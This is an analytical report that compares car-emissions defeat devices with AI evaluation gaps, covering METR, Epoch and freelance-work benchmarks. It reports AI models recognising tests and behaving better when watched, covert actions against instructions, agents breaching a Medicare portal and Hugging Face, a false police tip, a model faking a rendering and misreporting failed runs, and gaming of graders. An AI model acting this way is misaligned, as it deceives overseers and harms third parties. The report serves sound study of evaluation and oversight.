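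The American authorities moved faster than the European ones, but still took 16 months to issue a notice of violation. The EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) began investigating in May 2014, the month the study came out. In December Volkswagen said it had found the cause and recalled nearly 500,000 cars. CARB tested repaired cars the following May and was not satisfied. On 3 September 2015 Volkswagen executives admitted that the cars contained the software, and on 18 September the EPA issued the notice. It covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* puts their emissions at up to 40 times the limit.

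Volkswagen had been selling the cars for more than five years when the study was published, and the notice came sixteen months later.

### A defeat device in a crowd

A *defeat device* is hardware or software that weakens emission controls outside test conditions. Volkswagen's software detected laboratory tests from ordinary sensor readings, such as speed, running time and the position of the steering wheel, which isn't turned when a car is tested on rollers. The car ran its NOx controls fully when the readings matched an official test and at reduced strength otherwise.

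Full NOx control can burn extra fuel, use up urea that the owner has to refill, and wear out parts sooner. A manufacturer that switches it off on the road can therefore sell a cheaper or more convenient car that still passes the test.

European law banned defeat devices but made exceptions, including one for protecting the engine, which many manufacturers relied on. Some reduced their emission controls below 17 °C, which covers much of the year in northern Europe, and others did so once the engine had run for about as long as the test lasts. Gieseke and Gerbrandy thought such settings were rarely justified on technical grounds, and concluded that most diesels seemed to use some strategy of this kind. After the scandal several manufacturers widened the temperature range in which the controls worked fully, which suggests that their engines had not needed so much protection.

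So many diesels in Europe exceeded the limit that Volkswagen did not stand out. Suppose nine manufacturers tune their cars to the test, and those cars emit between two and seven times the limit on the road. A tenth manufacturer uses software that recognises the test, and its cars emit five times the limit. An analyst who looks for the largest gap will investigate one of the other nine. The experts who testified to the inquiry already had two explanations for a large gap, an unrealistic test and cars tuned to it, and these seemed sufficient.

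More measurements of the same kind did not change their minds. In October 2014 the ICCT (2014) combined the American results with European ones, covering 15 diesel cars, 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. It was the most thorough on-road study of modern diesels at the time, but Volkswagen's cheating stayed secret for another eleven months.

There were also precedents. General Motors had agreed in 1995 to spend about $45 million to settle charges over defeat devices in 470,000 Cadillacs, and in 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines faced an $83.4 million penalty. Anyone who had given fraud even a small chance would have wanted a test that could distinguish it from ordinary tuning.

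Such a test has to differ from the official one in ways the software was not written to detect. Repeating the official test is useless because the software detects the repeat too. Reading the code in advance is also impractical because, experts told the inquiry, engine software is too complex. In 2017 the Commission advised national authorities to vary the test conditions unpredictably. According to TU Dresden (2025), on-road tests brought the NOx emissions of new diesels into line with the limits, but the inquiry warned that such tests could not entirely rule out defeat devices.

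### Hyundai, Kia and Mitsubishi

The two best-known cases of false fuel figures involved no software that recognised a test. The manufacturers submitted rolling-resistance values that were too low.

In November 2012 the EPA announced that Hyundai and Kia had overstated the fuel economy of about 900,000 cars from model years 2011 to 2013. Drivers' complaints that they could not reach the advertised mileage had given the agency a reason to investigate, and its own audit tests gave worse results than the companies had reported. The EPA confirmed the overstatement within about two years of the first affected cars going on sale. Most labels fell by only one or two miles per gallon, which is small compared with the ordinary gap between laboratory and road, so a chart of average gaps might have shown nothing unusual. The companies blamed errors in their test procedure.

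Mitsubishi built very small cars for Nissan, and when Nissan tested them while working on a successor, the results did not match the official fuel-economy figures. In April 2016 Mitsubishi admitted to false data for about 625,000 of these cars, and it emerged that the company had used improper test methods since 1991. Japanese officials had relied on the resistance values that manufacturers supplied. Customers did not expose the problem either, because a constant overstatement of 5 or 10% is hard to distinguish from the other reasons a car uses more fuel than its label says.

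| Case | What led to the discovery | How long it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyundai and Kia, fuel economy | Drivers' complaints, then the EPA's own tests | About two years | Caught |
| Volkswagen, diesel NOx | Road tests of three cars | About seven years from the first sales | Late |
| Mitsubishi, fuel economy | Tests by a partner company | About 25 years | Missed |
| Plug-in hybrids, CO2 | On-board fuel meters | The gap is public and growing | Disputed |

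"Missed" means that the gap played no part in the discovery. Plug-in hybrids are the reverse case, with a gap that everyone can see. Most of that gap comes from an assumption that regulators wrote into the rules, although environmental campaigners treat the gap as a scandal.

Four cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and they include only cheating that someone eventually found. But in all three cases that ended in exposure, the decisive evidence was a new measurement of particular cars by someone other than the manufacturer.

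### When an AI model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's ability to tell a test from real use. Unlike a defeat device, it can arise without anyone programming it. Models learn from huge amounts of text, some of which describes AI tests, and many tests look artificial. For example, a scenario might include a company with a made-up name and an inbox where every e-mail relates to the same temptation.

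Awareness does harm only if the model behaves differently because of it. When it does, the result of a safety test is

misbehaviour in the test = (1 − d) × u + d × r

Here d is the share of tests the model recognises, u is its rate of misbehaviour on tests it does not recognise, and r is its rate of misbehaviour on tests it does. The following figures are invented.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
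| Share of tests recognised (d) | 50% | 90% |
| Misbehaviour when it suspects nothing (u) | 1% | 1% |
| Misbehaviour when it recognises a test (r) | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Misbehaviour in the test | 0.55% | 0.19% |
| Misbehaviour in use | 1% | 1% |

The new model looks almost three times as safe, but only its ability to recognise a test has improved. The gap between test and field results grows from 0.45 to 0.81 percentage points. No one has leaked a question or trained on the benchmark, and a fresh test in the same style would give the same reassuring result.

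The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a mixture of test transcripts and real ones and have it rate how likely each is to be a test. The usual score is the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for human raters.

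This shows what a model can do when asked. Evaluators also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, to see whether it raises the possibility unprompted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, found such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audits. The model may have recognised the test in more of them, because it can do so without writing it down.

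In a third method, researchers find patterns of activity inside the model that accompany the idea of a test, suppress them and run the test again. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour increased in some tests. This is the most informative of the three methods because it measures how recognising a test affects behaviour. It can also go wrong, since suppressing a pattern may disturb other things the model needs to behave well.

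In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from a larger d instead of a smaller u. All these models are now old, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to be worse at recognising tests.

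### Tests built from real traffic

If artificial scenarios give a test away, evaluators can use real conversations instead, as in a method OpenAI described in December 2025. The evaluator takes past conversations, removes information that could identify the user, deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write its own. An automatic judge then checks that reply for misbehaviour. Because the request came from a real person, its wording gives the model no reason to suspect a test.

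Other parts of the replay may still reveal that it is a test. If the task involves sending e-mails or changing files, the evaluator can't let the model repeat those actions on the original user's account or computer, and has to simulate them. If the simulation's responses are too neat, they are a clue. The new model might also notice that another model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation.

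Evaluators can check how well replays pass for real traffic by mixing them with fresh traffic and asking the model to tell the two apart. A score near 0.5 is encouraging, though the model might notice a difference while working on a task and fail to report it when asked.

Old conversations also contain only what people asked of the old model. If users give its successor access to their bank accounts, the replays will not cover that use until some people have already tried it.

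### Why the comparison has to include use

If a model passes every variation of a test that an evaluator can think of, either it behaves well or it recognised the variations too, and more tests of the same kind can't show which. The research centre's diesel was easier to test because its controls depended on temperature, so changing the temperature revealed the dependence, whereas nobody has a list of the clues that a language model might use.

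Records of real use don't have this problem, because they show the behaviour that matters. A model may mistake real users for a test and behave better as a result. That would narrow the gap, at least until the model learned to tell real use from a test.

The difficulty is the number of records. Volkswagen's software weakened the controls in most ordinary driving, so three cars and a few weeks on the road were enough. Serious misbehaviour by an AI model may be very rare. If it occurs in one conversation in 100,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

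1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^n

If a behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one case, and a test of 100,000 has a 63% chance. An evaluator needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95% chance. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 cases in that time.

Detecting a change takes more conversations. Suppose the rate doubles from one in 100,000 to two. With 1.2 million conversations from each version, an evaluator would expect 12 cases from the old version and 24 from the new one. That difference of 12 has a standard error of about 6, so it would barely be statistically significant, and the observed difference would fall short of significance about half the time.

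No one can read 1.2 million conversations, so an automatic judge has to screen them. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will raise about 1,200 false alarms alongside the 12 real cases. People can review that many, but only if the company keeps the conversations and gives reviewers access.

Evaluators often avoid such numbers by building scenarios that make misbehaviour tempting, which can raise its rate from one in 100,000 to one in ten. But these contrived scenarios are also the easiest for a system to recognise as tests. The rarer the behaviour, the more tempting the scenario has to be, and the less it resembles ordinary use.

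### The incidents of 2026

AI developers now publish some of the misbehaviour they find outside planned tests. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases involving its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. In one case, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

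*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. The police complained that it had taken two months to detect and report this, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

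These cases are better evidence than a test result in one respect, because the websites and the consequences were real. But they don't give an incident rate, which would also require the number of tasks in which nothing went wrong. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will also find more cases, and so look worse, than one that doesn't.

Several of the incidents began inside evaluations, so they are only partly field evidence. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, concluded that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. The agents apparently knew they were being tested, and knowing this made them behave worse. In the formula, r was larger than u, so the gap had the opposite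 sign to the one we would expect if models always behaved best in tests.

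## What comparisons of AI benchmarks with real work have found

Incidents can reveal that a model misbehaves outside a planned test, but calculating a performance gap requires a benchmark result and a field result for the same model, preferably on the same tasks. The maintainer study that METR published in March 2026 comes closest to meeting this requirement.

### The same code, judged twice

METR asked four software maintainers whether they would add fixes that five AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified to their projects' code. Two of the maintainers came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one from Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one from pytest, which runs tests. Together they covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet from mid-2024 and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025.

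The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written fixes on GitHub, much as they would review any contribution, and METR did not tell them who had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR used them to check whether the tests reject good work. Among them, it found a valid fix for only one of the 27 problems they addressed, though the sample was not random. In the main results, METR assumed that maintainers would reject anything that failed the tests.

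The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Since even good human work often fails a second review, METR divided the AI models' results by this baseline:

adjusted acceptance = share of AI fixes accepted / 0.68

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted acceptance rate is 50%.

Without this adjustment, the gap between the automatic score and the maintainers' acceptance rate is 34.9 percentage points instead of 24.2. These two gaps imply that the five models' fixes passed the automatic tests about 58% of the time on average, and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Before the adjustment, the maintainers would have merged about 39 of every 100 AI fixes that passed the tests, compared with 68 of every 100 human ones. METR says that roughly half of the passing fixes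 would not be merged. Based on these averages, the share is 42% with the adjustment and 61% without it.

The 68% baseline comes from only 47 reviews, so it has a standard error of about seven points, which METR left out of its error margins. The gap is still large at either end of that range, about 20 points if maintainers would really accept 61% of human fixes and about 27 if they would accept 75%.

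Maintainers rejected some fixes mainly because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some because they broke other code, and some because they did not solve the problem. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* points out that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors, which the automatic tests are meant to catch.

The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its fixes that passed the tests did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 hardly improved the acceptance rate, but its work was closer to acceptable, because many fixes that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, which was GPT-5's weak point.

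Strict reviewers can't explain the whole gap. METR also counted the fixes that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, a threshold that about 85% of the human fixes met. By this measure, the models again scored about half as high as they did on the automatic tests.

METR also converted the results into a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the automatic tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These figures are rough because most SWE-bench problems take similar amounts of time and METR had to extrapolate.

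The agents had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments, make changes and submit again. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the quality problems, so it does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Other conditions were also artificial, since maintainers worked on old versions of their projects without the usual automatic checks. They also waived the rule that contributors must supply tests, which helped the AI models.

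### Why the maintainer gap is weak evidence of gaming

The automatic tests and the maintainers judge the same code, so neither harder tasks nor new users can explain the difference between their verdicts. This is an advantage over most comparisons of tests with real use. But judging the same code also means that the gap might not reveal contamination. A model that has memorised the human fix will pass the tests, and the maintainers will often accept its answer too. Memorisation then raises both results and may even shrink the gap.

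METR's study measures the gap between results under two grading standards. A developer could widen this gap by training a model to pass tests by any means. The gap could also exist without such training, because the tests never checked whether code was readable. METR did not examine how the developers had trained their models, so its results fit both explanations.

The trend of 9.6 points a year is no more conclusive. It shrinks among the leading models, and the three projects disagree:

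| Project | Average gap (points) | Growth per year (points) | Standard error of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | +21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest | 43.1 | +23.7 | 10.5 |

The same five models worked on all three projects. If their developers had increasingly trained them only to pass tests, one would expect the gap to grow in scikit-learn too. The samples are small, so chance could explain much of the disagreement.

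Whether the gap grew or shrank over time depends on the unit. METR's adjusted and unadjusted trends together imply that the automatic score rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted acceptance by about 18, so the gap widened in percentage points. But acceptance was lower to begin with, so it grew faster in proportion, by about 55% of its average level per year compared with 49% for the automatic score. As a share of the automatic score, the gap therefore shrank slightly.

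Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* draws a much bleaker conclusion from the same data, that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. Its author compared how well a rising line, a single step up towards the end of 2024, and a flat line described the acceptance rates. For each, the author left out one model at a time, predicted its acceptance rate from the others, and averaged the squared errors. The flat line had the lowest average error, 0.0100, followed by the step with 0.0117 and the rising line with 0.0129.

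If that were right, none of the rise in the automatic score would have shown up in the maintainers' verdicts. But the square roots of those numbers give typical errors of 10.0, 10.8 and 11.4 percentage points, so the flat line's advantage is less than 1.5 points, based on five models. The method also penalises a sloping line whenever it leaves out the first or last model, because the line then has to extrapolate. The comparison is a fair reason to doubt METR's upward slope, but it is hardly evidence that progress had stopped.

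Readers of *Are LLMs not getting better?* on the forum LessWrong raised another problem, which is that its sample mixes flagship models with cheaper ones and ends just before Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Many programmers thought those two models, which are now also old, were noticeably better.

### Whether AI saves programmers time

A programmer can correct and use a fix that no maintainer would merge, or lose hours to one that looked fine. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised trial of how AI affects working time. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

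Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster, so users' impressions are evidently a poor substitute for measuring how long tasks take.

At the time of the trial, the best models could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR says its later maintainer study makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. But a 52% success rate and a 19% slowdown are in different units, so subtracting one from the other doesn't measure the gap. The trial also included the time an expert spends explaining a task, waiting for the answer and checking it, which the benchmark leaves out.

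METR then repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that AI shortened tasks by about 18% for programmers who had returned from the first trial and by about 4% for new recruits. Neither result was statistically significant. METR thought the true saving was probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial rather than risk having to do them without AI. Those are presumably the tasks where AI helps most.

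The estimated benefit of using the tools rose between the two trials, as benchmark scores did, but the size of the rise is unreliable because who took part and which tasks they submitted also changed. This problem will get worse as the tools improve, since fewer people will agree to work without them. Neither trial provides evidence about whether evaluations were gamed.

### Same index score, different work

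Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and also grades models on work its own staff do. The grading began with *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks in February 2026. The agents failed all of the tasks, and Ho proposed repeating such checks as models improved.

A larger round followed in October, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and the design of experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. Each had one attempt and no human help.

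In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders checked the AI models' work against a list of the requirements they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over, but at 65% somebody still has to find and correct the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

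In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, graded the successors of both leaders. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The two leading models now had very different results:

| | Index, October | Work score, October | Index, November | Work score, November |
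|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1, then 5.2 | 166 | 65% | 174 | 82% |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, then GPT-6.2 Astra | 169 | 65% | about 174 | 65% |

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported Fable 5.2's score of 174 as a record, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it a few days later. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's new model gained about five points on the index but did no better at Epoch's work, while Anthropic's improved on both. OpenAI's result is the nearest AI equivalent to that of the redesigned Volkswagen Passat, which used less fuel in the laboratory but hardly any less on the road.

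One possible explanation, from Mowshowitz's commentary *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), is that the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. Mowshowitz also reports that most user feedback was negative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had more work to do on making its new models "nice to work with".

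A model that has learned to produce what scores well with automatic graders would be overfitting, and perhaps gaming, but Epoch's comparison can't distinguish this from task mismatch. Benchmarks in the index mostly have clear answers, while much of Epoch's work requires judgement about what matters. Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks and work diverge: benchmarks measure progress against earlier models rather than against people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them, which is the only one of the three that is gaming.

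Luck could also explain part of the 17-point difference. Suppose a model's score on one task typically varies by 20 points from one attempt to the next. If each model attempts ten tasks once, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of about nine points. A 17-point difference would then be only suggestive.

Epoch also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models have mastered makes sense if the aim is to find what AI still can't do, but each removal widens the gap between benchmark scores and the work score a little, even if the models perform no worse in use. For example, if ten remaining tasks average 65% and the one removed would have scored 100%, the full set would average 68%.

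### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, shows that scores on realistic work can rise quickly too. It contains 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The score is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

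| Date | Best result | Projects (out of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These two models also tied on Epoch's index in October, at 169, and Fable 5.2 beat them on both measures. The models therefore ranked in much the same order on the benchmark index as on the freelance work, in contrast to Epoch's November result.

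Part of the rise is due to the software around the models, which the evaluators had improved by mid-2026. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, each agent could use more than 30 professional programs and work on a project for up to 24 hours. A second agent then criticised the result like a demanding client, and the first revised it. METR's agents had no such chance to revise, so the two studies measure different aspects of what a model can deliver.

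Human evaluation makes the scores more believable. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a rendering of a 3D design, and the fake could be detected only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shapes. An automatic judge that checked only the picture could have given the model credit.

Still, the index is a fixed set of old projects, and no client is waiting for the work or can change the brief halfway through. This makes it more a benchmark with realistic tasks than a record of actual use. The same projects have no separate official score, so the index alone provides no performance gap to track. Anthropic now publishes its score on the index at a product launch, which gives developers a reason to train for this kind of project, so a future rise might need the same checks as a rise on any other benchmark.

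The index shows that recent progress extends beyond artificial tests. An increase from 6 projects to 99 in 13 months is far too large to be due to chance, and any part of it that came from better surrounding software is still useful to a paying client. The model that reached 99 still fell short of the professional on 141 projects.

### Twenty-eight disappointing deployments

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* covers more fields than any of these studies. It is a position paper that sorts cases (28 according to the abstract, 25 according to the discussion) into three kinds of failure: measuring a convenient substitute for what matters, measuring too early, and reporting an average that hides harm to particular groups.

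The programming cases illustrate the first two. Code generators with high test scores introduced security flaws in nearly 40% of their solutions in one experiment. Students who finish an exercise with an AI assistant may be no better at the next one without it. The paper therefore proposes to measure

utility = a person's capability after using the system − capability before

For the student, this would mean using an unaided test some weeks later instead of the grade on the assisted exercise. A system with a perfect benchmark score can have negative utility by that measure.

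One medical case comes close to showing a true performance gap. A tool from the software company Epic warns hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the tool on nearly 28,000 patients. They measured how often it gave a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the usual alarm setting, the tool missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alarms for 18% of all hospital patients.

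Both results use the same measure, which is rare in this literature. But the researchers and Epic did not define sepsis in exactly the same way, and one validation can't show a trend. The tool is also an older kind of prediction model, not generative AI.

The collection can't show how common such failures are, because the authors looked for deployments that illustrate the problem. Someone who collected 28 successes could draw the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes some of the pattern to Goodhart's law, but most of its cases involve a poorly chosen measure rather than a developer who manipulated one.

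### The 37% gap and the household robots

Articles about business software often claim that AI agents perform 37% worse in deployment than in the laboratory, and they usually cite *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) as the source. *Beyond Accuracy* introduced the CLEAR framework, arguing that companies should judge agents on cost, latency, efficacy, assurance and reliability instead of on accuracy alone.

Its main experiment was another benchmark, which ran six agents on 300 business tasks but did not test them in companies' live systems. Fifteen experts also judged how well different measures predict success in production, and their judgments correlated more strongly with the CLEAR score (0.83) than with accuracy (0.41). These judgments are useful, but they are opinions about likely success rather than records of what happened to customers.

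The paper also highlights a drop from 60% success in a single run to 25% when an agent has to succeed eight times in a row, which measures consistency on the same test. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task would succeed eight times in a row on only 1.7% of them (0.6^8). The 25% therefore suggests that the agent handles some tasks reliably and others hardly at all, which matters a great deal to a business. Neither this drop nor the 37% is the AI counterpart of the gap in cars, because a percentage can't serve as a baseline for a trend unless we know the tasks, customers and period behind it.

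Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* contrasts a robot success rate of 89.4% in simulation with one of 12% on household tasks. The simulation figure comes from RLBench, a set of short jobs for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer. Household chores are longer and involve many more objects, and a robot that makes one mistake may fail the whole chore.

Task length alone could produce most of the difference. If a robot succeeds at 89.4% of short steps and a chore consists of 19 such steps in a row, it will finish the chore 0.894^19, or about 12%, of the time. Nobody has shown that household chores work this way, but because they might, one can't attribute the 77-point difference to the move from simulation to reality. To measure the effect of that move, researchers would have to run the same robot on the same chores in both settings.

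### No AI series matches the cars yet

The car researchers compared official fuel consumption with consumption on the road, in the same unit, for cars from 17 successive years. The AI comparisons cover much shorter periods, and most don't measure benchmark and field performance in the same unit.

| Comparison | Common unit for test and use | Period | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICCT, road fuel use | Yes | 2001 to 2017 | 1.3 million cars |
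| METR, maintainers | Yes | Mid-2024 to September 2025 | 5 models |
| METR, working time | No | Early 2025 to early 2026 | Changing tools |
| Epoch AI, own work | No | February to November 2026 | Changing models and tasks |
| Remote Labor Index | No separate official score | October 2025 to November 2026 | Changing models and software |

Only METR's maintainer study measures a gap on the same tasks for several generations of models, and it covers about 15 months. Extending it would help a good deal. If METR spread the same number of models and reviews over 30 months, the standard error of the trend would fall by half, from 5.5 points a year to about 2.8, and growth of 9.6 points a year would be clearly visible. (This counts only the uncertainty in the pass rates, as METR did, and not the choice of models.)

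The benchmark may not last that long, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the automatic tests on 63 of the 95 problems, or 66%. At 28 points a year, the score would reach 100% in about 15 months, and after that only the maintainers' verdicts could change. The NEDC had no such limit, because a car's official consumption could always fall a little further. When scores on an AI benchmark rise fast enough to be interesting, they may reach the maximum before anyone has collected enough field results to tell whether the gap was growing.

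## What field records an AI warning system would need

Most comparisons of AI benchmarks with real work have been one-off studies of models already on sale. A warning system would have to start keeping records on the day a version comes out and record the same facts about every later version. Nobody can reconstruct a year later what users asked for, which version answered them and how many gave up.

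An analyst can learn much about a car's field performance from its fuel use, distance travelled and identification number. An AI model does so many kinds of work that an analyst needs more information to tell whether poor field results come from a worse model, harder tasks or newer users.

### One record for each task

Each item below lets an analyst check an innocent explanation for a growing gap.

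| Item to record | Innocent explanation to check |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | The product changed but kept its name |
| Surrounding software, such as instructions and tools | The same model now works with different tools |
| Type of task | Users brought other kinds of work |
| Difficulty, judged from the request alone | Users brought harder work |
| User's experience with the product | Many newcomers joined |
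| Attempts and corrections | Users give up sooner, or help less |
| Outcome, and who judged it | The standard of success changed |
| Later reversal, with the reason | Users now notice faults sooner, or later |

The model version is often missing from field records, even though it seems like the easiest item to record. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected the logs of 635,886 sessions in which AI agents worked on public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model's name is missing from the logs of 25.3% of the sessions.

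The product people use can change how they work with the same model. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, a series of usage reports by Anthropic (2026), reports that the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in the company's chat and Cowork products, but a single prompt in its programming tool, Claude Code. If users moved between these products, an average across them could shift without any change in the model.

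Success rates depend heavily on the type of task. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) put Claude's success rate at 78% for everyday personal tasks and 61% for software development. If a tenth of all use moved from software to personal tasks, the overall rate would rise by 1.7 points. Shifts nearly this large do happen. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of chat conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because students were on holiday.

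The same edition found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 points more often than newer users. The difference was about 3 points within the same kind of task, and 4 after further controls. If the share of experienced users fell from 60% to 40%, a 4-point difference would lower average success by only 0.8 points. That is a small effect, but it could tip a sensitive alarm. (Experience may not be the cause, since people who got poor results may have left before six months were up.)

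Difficulty is harder to record. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises research suggesting that maintainers tend to accept large changes less often than small ones. A better model could therefore have more of its changes rejected because it attempts larger ones. Whoever rates a task's difficulty should see only the request, because someone who knows that the model finished quickly may rate the task as easy.

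The same judge also has to rate difficulty throughout a series, because switching judges partway could create a trend by itself. Epoch AI asked three AI models how long an engineer without AI would need for each of 7,524 changes to OpenAI's programming tool Codex. The models largely agreed on which changes were bigger, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. A few broad bands of difficulty are therefore safer than estimates in hours.

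Unless records link attempts at the same task, an analyst can't tell whether a user succeeded after a failed attempt. Suppose a model succeeds on half of all attempts, and users try again once when it fails. They get what they want 75% of the time, but an analyst who sees each attempt separately will report 50%. Anthropic has this problem with requests that other companies' software sends to Claude, because nothing links one request to the next. It rates 49% of these requests as successful, compared with 67% of chat conversations, and thinks the chance to clarify and correct in chat may explain part of the difference.

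The records would also need to include people's corrections. If people quietly repair a model's work, its field results will look better than they should. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined 325 accepted changes that a public dataset credits to AI agents. The agent had made all the substantive edits in 67.1% of them, a person had made some in 21.8%, and a person had made them all in 6.2%.

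### How outcome measures mislead

Even a complete record needs a definition of success, and each practical measure can go wrong in either direction.

| Measure | How it can hide a worse model | How it can make a good model look worse |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Users stop checking | Busy maintainers never reply |
| Code still in place after some weeks | Nobody uses or maintains it | The project improves code that worked |
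| Few repeat requests | Disappointed users leave | Interested users ask for refinements |
| Expert grading of a sample | Experts miss what only the user knows | Experts are stricter than users |

Acceptance is the easiest record to collect, but it depends heavily on which project is deciding. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined AI agents' attempts to make software run faster. Projects that had previously accepted at most 40% of agents' changes accepted 33% of these, while projects that had accepted more than 90% accepted 84%. Few new versions of a model could change the acceptance rate by as much as that 51-point gap. If a new version happened to be used on more of the sceptical projects, it would look worse than its predecessor even if its changes were just as good.

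Sometimes no person decides whether to accept an agent's change. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) looked at 230 agent-written changes that established projects had accepted in May and June 2026, and found no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. Claude Code had the highest acceptance rate of the seven agents listed, 91.5%, but only a third of its accepted changes in the sample had a human reviewer, the lowest share reported for any agent.

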